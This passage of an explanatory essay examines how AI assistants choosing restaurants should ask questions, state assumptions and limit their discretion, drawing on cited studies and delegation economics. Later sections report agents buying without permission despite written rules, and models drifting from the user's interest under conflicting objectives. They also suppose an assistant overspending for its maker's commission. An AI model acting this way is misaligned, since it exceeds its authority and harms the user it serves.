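The researchers also tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's images were closer to the photograph, and its rounds were shorter, at 440 seconds compared with 534.

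However, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the effort an assistant requires. Someone reading at a desk may prefer one long question to two short ones, but a rider listening in a car may not.

Choosing a restaurant is harder in two other respects. The participants could check the photograph whenever they liked, but a rider has nothing similar to consult and may not know the answer. The training reward also counted every detail equally, so an assistant trained this way to choose restaurants would be penalized as much for overlooking a preference about salsa as for overlooking an allergy.

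### Alternatives to a question

An assistant can state its assumption and carry on. It might say "I'll take you to a taco counter unless you'd rather sit down", and the car would leave a few seconds later. Riders who want tacos, which is the more likely case, don't have to do anything. If 80% of riders who want a sit-down dinner speak up before the car leaves, the expected value is $9.52, so asking a question is better only if it costs less than $0.48 more than the announcement. If nobody listens to the announcement, the expected value is $7.60 again.

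Stating an assumption didn't make up for missing detail in a study of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at how three junior researchers reworded questions that hadn't produced a satisfactory answer. The researchers' first versions often lacked a precise technical term, a preference about the answer, or a scope such as a place or period. Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of detail from the questions in three existing tests, and graded the agents' reports against the full questions.

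Removing all three kinds lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. The citations in the reports were about as accurate as before, so a reader could get a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. One original question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

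The researchers sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The table gives the results for the vaguest questions in ResearchQA, one of the tests.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
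| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

In three of the four kinds of vague question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since the agents may have noticed mainly the most serious gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. Nobody had a chance to correct the assumption, either. A reader who finds a wrong assumption in a finished report has to start again, but a rider who hears "taco counter" before the car moves can easily change the destination.

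The assistant can also offer three options. This works best if they differ in whatever the assistant is unsure about. If it doesn't know whether the rider wants to sit down, it can offer a taco counter, a restaurant with table service and a food truck, so that one tap answers the question and chooses the destination. A choice among three taco counters wouldn't answer it. The rider may also notice something that matters to them, such as a long drive, that the assistant wouldn't have thought to ask about.

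But a list leaves some of the work to the rider, as Google's Ask Maps does. When the assistant is 95% sure, having a choice is worth only $0.40 to the rider, who may not want to compare three restaurants for that amount. A list can also miss ask-only details, since seeing three restaurants may not remind the rider to mention that six people are coming.

The assistant can also take an action that is easy to undo. Horvitz recommends giving users a quick way to stop an unwanted service, and doing less when the program is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an assistant could make a reservation that the rider can cancel for free, or drive toward a group of restaurants before choosing one.

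The assistant can delay its question while the rider can easily undo its actions, but it should ask before the next step that the rider can't reverse. Huang and colleagues recommend asking before any action that depends on the missing information. On the taco trip, the assistant could set off without asking anything, then ask how many people are coming before paying a deposit.

The rider also has to notice the mistake in time to correct it. They can see that the car is heading for the wrong neighbourhood, but they may not find out that the assistant booked a table for two until six people arrive. If a peanut allergy is involved, the assistant should ask before it orders food, because the rider may not discover the mistake until they have eaten.

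## When people do not yet know what they want

A question helps only if the rider can answer it. Most riders can say how many people are coming tonight, but fewer can say whether they want tortillas made from freshly ground corn, because many have never compared them with other tortillas. If the rider has no preference yet, the assistant can't find one by rewording the question or reading a longer trip history.

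### How people form preferences

An assistant that tries to discover a rider's taste in restaurants assumes that the rider already has a complete ranking of them. Psychologists who study decisions argue that people often form part of that ranking while they are choosing. They use the term preference construction for forming a preference while seeing options or learning about them, rather than retrieving one already held.

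According to *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they work out specific preferences from more basic values. A rider may value comfort, novelty and a small bill, yet have no opinion about a taqueria with one long shared table until somebody suggests it. People also look for cues while they work this out, such as an assistant's short list, and these cues may be helpful or manipulative.

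Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, trace this to people's limited capacity to process information, which leads them to use different strategies for different tasks. A rider choosing between two taquerias might weigh everything about both, but if there were forty, the same rider might rule out anything over $20, take the first that looks good, and so choose a different place.

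Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* supports this view with studies in which people gave systematically different answers to questions that should be equivalent. For example, a rider might choose a taco counter over a sit-down restaurant but offer to pay more for the sit-down meal. An assistant's estimate of that rider's taste would then depend partly on how it asked.

Some preferences may exist before anyone asks about them. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses Simonson's (2008) objection that people also have inherent preferences. A rider who has never eaten mole may already be disposed to love it, in which case an assistant could guess correctly before the rider has an opinion. But the rider couldn't confirm the guess before tasting the dish.

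### Price, atmosphere and masa

Economists sort a product's features by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, separates search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which buyers can check before they buy, from experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, which they can't. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers may be unable to judge even after they buy.

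Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) includes the example of a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city who can't be sure that the driver is taking the shortest route. A passenger who lets the assistant choose the restaurant similarly can't be sure that it has picked the best destination.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses the same three categories for a different purpose. Its model, CoPref, describes what a person needs to form a preference about a feature. The table applies both ideas to a restaurant. Masa is the corn dough used for tortillas. A kitchen can grind it from whole cooked corn or mix it from packaged flour.

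| Kind of feature | Example | When a diner can judge it | What helps a diner form a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | Before going | A question |
| Experience | Atmosphere | Once there | Examples to react to |
| Credence | How the kitchen makes its masa | Perhaps never | An explanation |

The last two columns can differ. For example, a diner may realise from three photographs that they want somewhere quiet, even though they can learn what a room is really like only by sitting in it.

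### Twenty-five people and a sweater

Saracay and colleagues first checked whether people need this kind of help. They had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked each one ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation.

Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Across the ten questions, 44% asked for both examples and explanations, and the other 56% asked for only one of the two. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had seen examples and 75% of those where they had read an explanation.

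The kind of help also varied from person to person. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of things to explain. For example, one rider needs to hear why masa matters, while another has made it for years and doesn't need the explanation.

The researchers recruited mostly young participants by word of mouth. They also counted any written answer as a preference, so some people may have typed something only because the form asked again. Still, a sweater is a familiar thing to buy, and none of the 25 participants gave a preference on all ten features when asked directly.

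### Helping a user recognise the right choice

Saracay and colleagues then built a test called CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user had a hidden target, a product that a real person had bought or rated highly. At the start, the average clothes shopper had preferences about roughly four of the target's 37 relevant features.

The assistant could talk to the user for up to five turns, search the catalogue and recommend five items. The user then picked one, using only the preferences they had formed by then, and the pair succeeded if the pick was the target item. The score depends on the user's pick because an assistant can find the right item for a user who still can't recognise it. For example, a rider with no opinion about masa can only guess between five taquerias that differ mainly in their masa.

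| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No model did better than 56% on any kind of product. The stronger models had more trouble learning what users wanted than searching for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when users were still forming them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when users could answer any question about what they wanted, and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations before they could answer about some features.

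The models asked questions and showed examples but rarely explained anything, and the median number of explanations was zero for every model. They also tended to describe examples using features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. An assistant that shows a rider three taquerias should therefore mention something the rider hasn't asked about, such as the masa.

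GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, did best on films and books. It typically used all five turns, whereas GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two and spent more effort searching. GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b scored lower on all three kinds of product when given the user's history, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

CoPref makes its users easier to help than real people, because one suitable example or explanation is always enough for them to form a preference, and they never forget a preference or change their minds. In other ways, CoShop is harder than real shopping. It sorts features using each person's purchase records, which made price a search feature for only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers. The other 86 couldn't answer a direct question about their budget, though most real shoppers could.

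Assuming a hidden target is a more basic simplification. Users in the model discover a fixed taste by learning what the target is already like, rather than forming a new preference. The model can't represent a rider who would have been equally happy at two restaurants, or one who came to like shared tables because the first place they saw had them.

### Preferences that bend or appear partway through

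*ACCORD* (2026) tests a wider range of preferences with simulated users, in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks. The table shows a restaurant example of each kind of preference and how fully Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five models, satisfied that kind in the tasks it completed.

| Kind of preference | Restaurant version | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated but firm | Six people are coming | 80% | 88% |
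| Flexible | A patio would be nice | 93% | 93% |
| Impossible, with a fallback | A table at seven, or eight if seven is full | 82% | 61% |
| Triggered by new information | Live music, once the rider hears that one place has it | 23% | 65% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the model got some credit even when it missed them.

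A triggered preference doesn't exist until the assistant mentions the relevant feature, so a general question such as "Anything else?" can't reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent shoppers only about two messages per task, so it had few chances to mention relevant features. However, the shopping score is based on only about 35 triggered preferences. In the travel tasks, the model chose from about 14 options per booking and could often identify the right one from the user's other preferences, which probably explains the higher score.

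In a second version of the test, each model had to state before every step whether it was unsure about the user's preferences. This didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 23% of travel tasks, down from 96%. Ning and colleagues' clarification phase had worked better, but their simulated user already knew every missing detail.

### When the car drives straight to its pick

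Someone who scrolls through five taquerias may notice that one grinds its own corn, wonder why that matters, and come away with a new preference even if they eat elsewhere. A passenger who asks a self-driving car for the best Mexican food within 3 miles and lets it choose learns only about the taqueria it picks.

When a car acts on the assistant's first choice, the passenger also loses a chance to correct that choice. With every model in CoShop, users who had complete preferences and complete descriptions picked the target more often than the assistant ranked it first. Few riders are that well informed, but the car gets no benefit from those who are.

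Over many dinners, the assistant may also mistake its own choices for the rider's. In the earlier example, it estimated from ten trips a 63% chance that a rider liked counter service. If it then sends the car to five more counter-service restaurants and counts each visit as the rider's choice, the same calculation gives 95%, even though the rider chose none of those five. As with the friend's choices, the assistant should leave its own out of the calculation unless the rider saw alternatives or commented on the meal.

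If people form and revise their tastes by choosing, a system fitted to their past choices may narrow those tastes. People also gladly leave choices to others, and this can broaden their tastes. They order whatever the chef recommends, or follow a friend to a place they would never have picked, and sometimes find a new favourite. But the chef hasn't studied the diner's last hundred orders, and the friend may want to surprise them. An assistant that always picks what a rider's history predicts is unlikely to broaden their tastes in the same way.

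A designer could tell the assistant to explore unfamiliar options. Suppose dinner at the rider's usual taqueria is worth $10 to them, and a first visit to an unfamiliar one is worth $7 on average, with a one in five chance that it becomes a new favourite worth $12 a visit. Trying the new taqueria loses an average of $3 in value tonight but adds an expected $0.40 to each later dinner, so the gain outweighs the loss after eight later dinners. An assistant that considers only tonight's dinner would never try it. Exploring makes sense for a resident who eats Mexican food every week, but not for a visitor who flies home tomorrow.

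Riders could also spend the effort they save on choices they care about more. Someone who lets the car pick a place for an ordinary lunch may have more patience for planning an anniversary dinner, and would then still get practice at making the choices that matter to them. But they might equally spend the time on routine tasks such as email.

### What recommendations do to variety

The closest evidence about restaurants comes from a simulation. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) used the real schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four American metropolitan areas. For about three simulated years, the simulated residents followed an algorithm's recommendation on every food trip, and the algorithms retrained each week on those visits.

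The algorithm that ranked places by how often a resident had already visited them predicted real visits best. It also kept sending people back to the same places and left them 15–21% more segregated by income than they were in reality. Two algorithms that relied more on other people's visits reduced segregation but sent different people to the same restaurants, so residents' visits overlapped 4.4 to 6.2 times as much as before.

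Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of the venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents. Retraining accounted for more than half of this loss, because a place that nobody visited dropped out of the data and then out of the recommendations. The simulation didn't measure the variety of each person's meals, and its residents couldn't get bored and refuse to go. The algorithms also recommended up to 20 places at a time, so an assistant that offers only one might narrow people's choices more.

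Weng and colleagues also tested a way of making the algorithms explore. It mixes an algorithm's usual score with a bonus for places that few people have visited:

new score = (1 − λ) × usual score + λ × bonus

Both parts run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose a popular taqueria scores 1 and gets no bonus, while an obscure one scores 0.6 and gets the full bonus. At a λ of 0.35, the obscure one gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.65.

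In Boston, this cut the share of unvisited venues by 54–75%, while the algorithms lost less than 15% of their accuracy at predicting past behaviour. That loss overstates the harm to diners, because a new suggestion counts as a mistake even if the person would have loved it. A version that matched each person's existing share of less popular places had little effect, since most people's share was small. An assistant that learns from a rider's habits how adventurous to be may therefore keep them as cautious as they are.

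Experiments with real users give mixed results. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw ten podcasts chosen to match their music listening, and the other saw ten that were popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalised suggestions raised the number of podcasts streamed by 29%, because more people tried a podcast.

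Among people who listened to at least one podcast, those with personalised suggestions listened to a range of categories that was 11.5% narrower on the researchers' measure, but variety across the group as a whole was 6% higher. The figure for individuals doesn't cleanly measure the effect of personalisation, because personalisation also changed who listened. Still, it shows how a recommender can lead more people to try something new while each of them samples a narrower range.

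Other studies find the reverse. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) includes an experiment in which two algorithms made each customer's purchases more varied but sales overall less varied. An example adapted from Holtz and colleagues shows how both can happen. Four diners each have a different favourite taqueria, A, B, C or D. A recommender persuades all four to alternate between A and B. Each diner now eats at two places instead of one, but C and D have lost their customers.

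Whether recommendations narrow people's taste therefore depends on the algorithm and on what people would have done without it. The risk for an individual is greatest when a system mostly repeats their own past visits.

### The pleasure of choosing

People who get more variety are not necessarily more satisfied. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service, but that may be because keen listeners both explore more and stay longer. Neither the restaurant simulation nor the podcast experiment measured whether people enjoyed something more when they had chosen it themselves, and *ACCORD* leaves out users' trust and frustration.

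A fairer test would send two groups of riders to the same taqueria. One group would pick it from a list, the other would let the car decide, and both would rate the meal afterwards. A company could also measure how much riders value choosing by offering them a discount to let the car pick between two restaurants they had rated equally. Someone who turned down a $2 discount would be paying $2 to choose, since they could expect an equally good dinner at either restaurant.

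John Horton raised this possibility when he presented the work of Shahidi and colleagues to economists in September 2025. For most of the talk, he treated shopping as a series of burdensome tasks that AI could take over, starting with "forming preferences". As a counterpoint, he cited Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy an envelope, in which the errand is part of the pleasure. In his slides, Horton called this "transaction costs as consumption" and predicted that people will eventually buy envelopes only because they want to.

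Such a rider benefits from the interruption that earlier counted against asking. When the assistant was 95% sure of the right kind of restaurant, letting the rider choose raised the expected value of dinner by only $0.40. If looking through the options is worth another $1 to the rider, the assistant should show them even though it has a very good guess. After a long day at work, the same rider might pay $1 to avoid the list, yet ask for the best Mexican food within 3 miles in exactly the same words.

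## How much discretion to hand over

A rider who enjoys choosing can leave less to the assistant by making a narrower request. "2400 Mission Street" leaves the assistant one destination, "best Mexican food within 3 miles" may leave it forty, and "somewhere nice" may leave it several hundred. Economists use the term "delegation set" for the options an agent may choose from, and every request determines the size of that set.

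Letting the assistant choose from a larger set of restaurants saves the rider effort and lets the assistant use what it knows, such as which kitchens are open late. But a larger set also includes more places the rider would dislike, so the assistant is more likely to pick one of them.

### When a vague request is worth making

Delegating a choice makes sense when:

effort saved + gain in quality > mismatch loss + cost of checking

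The gain in quality comes from information the person lacks. The mismatch loss is the chance that the assistant misjudges what the person wants, multiplied by the harm if it does. Checking includes reading the assistant's summary or watching where the car is going. The table applies the condition to three requests, using invented figures.

| Request | Effort saved | Gain in quality | Mismatch loss | Cost of checking | Net benefit |
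|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday lunch | $4 | $1 | 20% of $6 = $1.20 | $0.50 | $3.30 |
| Anniversary dinner | $10 | $5 | 15% of $100 = $15 | $3 | −$3 |
| Non-refundable trip | $60 | $40 | 10% of $1,500 = $150 | $10 | −$60 |

The assistant is half as likely to get the trip wrong as the lunch, yet the trip is by far the worst of the three to delegate. The result changes if the assistant plans the trip but stops before paying. Suppose reviewing the itinerary raises the cost of checking to $30 and cuts the chance of a bad trip to 1%. The net benefit is then $55, because the search provided most of the value and the user avoids most of the risk by reviewing the trip before paying.

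An assistant might not stop before paying unless someone tells it to. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan tested 16 AI models on clothing purchases and hotel bookings in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026). When told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, the models held back from 81% of hotel bookings that were suitable except for being non-refundable. They held back from only 10% when told to just buy the best match.

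### Where people will want agents first

Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why people will want AI agents, both on the left side of the condition. An agent can make better decisions than someone who is short of information or attention. It can also make similar or slightly worse decisions with far less effort. The lunch example mostly fits the second reason.

They expect adoption to start in markets where people already use human agents or large matching platforms, such as housing and job search. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many options that are hard to evaluate, and one side often has much more experience. For example, someone who buys a house once a decade may be dealing with people who sell houses every week.

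This seems compatible with the table, where high stakes count against delegating, because an estate agent searches and negotiates but the client still signs the contract. When the stakes are high, a better search is more valuable and a bad commitment does more harm, so people have good reason to delegate the search but decide for themselves whether to commit.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the chapter, Rothschild finds this prediction convincing for agents that fit into existing ways of working. But once businesses redesign their services around agents, the returns may come from small, frequent transactions that aren't worth a person's time, such as buying pieces of content for less than a cent. Lunch costs more than that but is also a frequent purchase, and a net benefit of $3.30 per lunch adds up to $825 over 250 working days.

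Rothschild also objects to judging agents against an all-knowing ideal when the real alternative is a person with limited time and vague preferences. A hungry passenger scrolling through reviews might do no better than an assistant with a 20% chance of choosing a disappointing lunch. In that case, the assistant's mistakes shouldn't count against delegating, because the passenger would have made as many alone.

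### Why "under $30 a head" can beat both extremes

People can also control an assistant by ruling options out. The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the problem of deciding which options to permit in 1977 and developed it in *On the Theory of Delegation*. The agent knows the right decision but prefers a somewhat different one. The principal, who delegates the decision, doesn't know the right one and can't use payments to correct the agent's preferences, so the principal can only choose which options to permit.

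Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, summarise Holmström's standard example. The right decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent always wants a decision higher than the right one by a fixed amount b, and the principal's loss is the square of the error.

Suppose the decision is how much to spend on dinner, with 0 standing for $10 a head and 1 for $35. The right amount depends on what nearby kitchens do well tonight, which the assistant can find out and the diner can't. The assistant leans 0.2 too high, or $5 a head, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. The diner could give it any of three instructions:

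- **Spend exactly 0.5.** The assistant's knowledge goes to waste. The squared error averages 1/12, or 0.083.
- **Spend whatever is right.** The assistant overspends by 0.2 every time, so the loss is always 0.2², or 0.040.
- **Spend no more than 0.8.** When the right amount is below 0.6, the assistant still overspends by 0.2 and the loss is 0.040. In the other 40% of cases it spends exactly 0.8, and the loss averages 0.013. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or 0.029.

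The last column of the table takes the square root of the average loss and converts it to dollars.

| Instruction | Average loss | Typical error per head |
|---|---|---|
| "Spend $22.50 a head" | 0.083 | $7.22 |
| No limit | 0.040 | $5.00 |
| "Under $30 a head" | 0.029 | $4.28 |

The best cap, c, follows from looking only at the evenings when it makes a difference. The assistant wants to spend b more than the right amount, so it hits the cap whenever the right amount is above c − b. On those evenings it spends exactly c, while the right amount is somewhere between c − b and 1. With squared errors, the best single figure for a group of evenings is their average, which is halfway between those two ends:

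c = (c − b + 1) / 2, so c = 1 − b

With a lean of 0.2, the cap is 0.8, or $30. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general version of this condition, which sets the cap at the decision the principal would choose if they knew only that the agent had hit the cap.

A limit of "under $30 a head" works because the assistant can still choose a cheap place when that is right. If the right amount is $27, the cap cuts the overspending from $5 to $3. If it is $35, the assistant spends $5 too little instead of $5 too much. No evening turns out worse than it would without a cap. A tighter cap doesn't have this advantage. At $25, the assistant underspends on so many evenings that the average loss is 0.040 again.

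The more the assistant leans toward higher prices, the lower the cap should be. At a lean of 0.5, or $12.50 a head, the best cap is $22.50. The assistant always spends exactly that much, so the diner might as well name the price.

A diner rarely knows how biased an assistant is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a single cap is still best if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors hurt much more than small ones. Laussel and Long (2019) find that voters who don't know a future politician's preferences should set a floor as well as a cap, and should widen the permitted range as the right decision becomes less certain. Similarly, a diner could say "between $15 and $30" in case the assistant favors cheap places, and a visitor who doesn't know local prices should allow a wider range.

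However, Anesi and Seidmann show that when only a few situations are possible, the principal should often leave gaps between the permitted options instead of allowing a whole range. Suppose every evening calls for either $10 tacos or a $35 dinner, and the assistant always wants to spend $5 more than the diner does. If the diner permits only those two prices, the assistant will choose the right one every time. On a taco night it would like to spend $15, and $10 is closer to that than $35. On a dinner night it would like to spend $40, so it picks $35.

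AI models seem to respect an explicit price cap. In Shimizu and colleagues' tests, under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought an otherwise suitable item 91% to 99% of the time when it cost 12% to 90% of the user's stated limit. They almost never bought it at 120% of the limit. Below the limit, the price made hardly any difference. An assistant told "under $30" may treat a $29 dinner as no worse than a $12 one, so a diner who would prefer to spend $15 has to say that too.

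### Approving a choice without really making it

Many current products protect the user by asking for approval, as Google's Ask Maps does before placing an order. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this may give the user less control than it seems to. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about the options will sensibly approve a well-informed subordinate's proposal, because overruling it blindly would probably lead to a worse outcome.

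Suppose a diner has a 20% chance of knowing enough about the local taquerias to pick their own favourite, and the assistant has a 90% chance of knowing enough to pick the one it prefers. The diner chooses on 20% of evenings. On another 72%, only the assistant knows enough, so the diner approves its pick. The assistant therefore has real authority on most evenings, even though the diner always makes the final decision.

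If the diner's favourite is worth $10 to them and the assistant's pick is worth $7 on average, the expected value is 0.2 × $10 + 0.72 × $7, or $7.04. Enough research to be informed half the time would raise it to $8.15, so the research is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1.11 an evening, which covers little time reading reviews.

Aghion and Tirole argue that bosses with too many decisions to make lose control. Similarly, someone who approves a dinner, a grocery order and a hotel on the same afternoon may not look closely at any of them.

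Keeping control also has a drawback. In their model, a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule them puts less effort into finding good projects. Software doesn't get discouraged, but the company that runs it pays for every search and might spend less on requests where users usually ignore the result.

Ball and Gao show how a principal can encourage an agent to do more research by restricting its options. If the agent's bias is small, the best set of options leaves out whatever the agent would choose if it had learned nothing. For example, a diner could ask for "somewhere very cheap or really special". The assistant then can't fall back on a safe, middling taqueria, so it has more reason to find out which kind of place suits the evening.

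### The better dinner the diner never sees

After the meal, the diner knows what the carnitas were like but not whether a better place had a free table. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) study this problem in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, where the principal can check the option the agent chose but doesn't know which others were available. Their original example was a competition regulator, who sees the merger a firm proposes but not the ones it decided against.

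Suppose eating at taqueria X is worth $4 more to the diner than eating at home, and eating at taqueria Y is worth $9 more, but the assistant's maker earns more from X. A rule of "at least 4 stars" permits both, so the assistant picks X. The diner has a decent meal and may give the assistant a good rating. If only Y has at least 4.5 stars, a rule of "at least 4.5 stars" forces the assistant to pick Y, but the diner eats at home whenever Y is full.

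The stricter rule is better if Y has a table on more than four evenings in nine, but the diner has to choose the rule without knowing how often Y has one. Armstrong and Vickers similarly find that the best rule forbids some options that would benefit the principal, because the agent may then offer something better.

More data on what people choose doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) makes this point formally about taxes. In its model, an AI agent decides how much a person works, and the government sees the person's income but not the rule the agent followed. Income is "welfare-opaque" if two economies could look identical to the government even though the same change in behaviour affects people's well-being differently in each.

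Suppose a tax leads someone to work an hour less each week. If they had been choosing their own hours well, such a small change would hardly matter to them, apart from the tax itself. The shorter week would help them if the agent had been overworking them, and harm them if the agent had been giving them too little work. The income records could be the same in all three cases. Similarly, a year of $25 dinners could reflect the diner's taste or an assistant that spends too much.

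Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 tests in which five AI models chose among work schedules, each scored by how good it was for the worker. When the researchers told the models to serve the worker faithfully, the models picked the top-scoring schedule every time. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the top-scoring schedule, GLM mostly chose less work, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen sometimes chose less and sometimes more.

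The researchers could detect these differences because they had written the scores and could see every option. The models' rankings matched the intended ranking much less closely when the models were given a formula instead of scores, and hardly at all when they were given only the underlying facts. Someone who asks for the "best" Mexican food gives neither a score nor a formula.

A diner could get some evidence by occasionally asking for the assistant's second choice, or by choosing every tenth dinner without the assistant and comparing the results. Both make checking more work, and one evening's comparison wouldn't prove much.

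### When a whole city delegates dinner

If an AI assistant picks a mediocre restaurant for one person, it has little effect on anyone else, but the same mistake across a city can change what restaurants charge. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two effects of the gap between what people want and what their agents buy. People end up with the wrong things at current prices, as if they had made the mistakes themselves, and prices stop reflecting what people want.

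The second effect disappears if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero. If assistants wrongly send some riders to a taqueria and wrongly steer about as many away, it has about as many customers as before. But riders who use the same assistant are likely to be affected by the same mistakes. If assistants everywhere were more likely to recommend venues with websites, as the systems in Pitenin's Bali audit were, taquerias with websites could charge more for the same food.

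Shared mistakes don't always hurt consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite Dai and Koh (2024), who show that distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. For instance, if assistants cared slightly more about price than their users do, taquerias would have more reason to cut prices. Diners might gain more from cheaper tacos than they lost from the occasional worse meal.

### Widening the limits with experience

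A person might start by letting an assistant recommend restaurants, then let it make cancellable bookings, and later let it pay. In Holmström's example, evidence that the assistant tends to overspend by $2.50 rather than $5 would justify raising the cap from $30 to $32.50. But a series of pleasant meals is weak evidence of this, because an assistant that overspends by $5 can also find pleasant meals.

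A good record is also better evidence for delegating small risks than large ones. If an assistant has chosen 20 lunches without a bad one, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. If a bad lunch costs $6, the expected loss is at most $0.84, so the rider can comfortably let it keep choosing. If a bad anniversary dinner costs $100, the expected loss could be up to $14, almost the same as the $15 that ruled out delegating in the table. After 60 good lunches, that limit would fall below $5 if lunches were a fair test of anniversary dinners, but they probably aren't.

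How much freedom people want to give an agent also varies. Shimizu and colleagues had 15 people imagine they were the shopper in a written profile and say how far an agent should go without asking. Even when the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible, participants did not let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. In most of those 37, they wanted the agent to confirm first.

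A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers about automatic buying predicted a median of 79% of their other answers. But a model that always asked first would often have been right too, because people allowed automatic buying in only a quarter of the clothing cases and half of the hotel cases. For the one person who labelled every case, a model trained on clothing or hotels scored 0.83 to 0.91 in the same domain but only 0.31 to 0.32 in the other. So an assistant that has learned when someone wants to approve a clothing purchase may have learned very little about when they want to approve a hotel booking.

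Written rules help, but models don't follow them reliably. When the researchers gave each model a short list of a person's rules, unauthorised purchases fell for all 16 models, but the best model still bought in 11% of the cases where it lacked permission, and the worst in 48%. The researchers drew the lists from the same cases they used in the test, so new situations could be harder. A limit that the payment system enforces, such as a signed mandate, is safer than an instruction that the model might ignore.

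A second model can do some of the checking. Shimizu and colleagues used one to review each proposed purchase and require confirmation if the product information didn't settle the shopper's main concern. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. However, the researchers had planted the weak evidence, and real product pages may be harder to judge.

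### What people say they would delegate

Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about 10% would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. This gap fits the earlier comparison of trips, where most of the benefit came from searching and most of the risk came from paying.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from none to all. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional work. Travel is the closest of these to a restaurant trip.

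People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. They wanted to delegate less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling, as someone who enjoys choosing a restaurant might. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas, but they didn't predict willingness to delegate once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

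Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and the person stays involved or keeps the final say. In written answers from people open to some automation, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and some asked for both. Only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, so some people may have assumed they would have the final say.

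The survey can't show whether experience makes people more willing to delegate. People who had already used AI for a task may have come to trust it, or they may have tried it because they were willing to delegate in the first place. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, starting when they first ask an assistant to recommend a lunch and continuing until they let it book and pay for a dinner without asking them.

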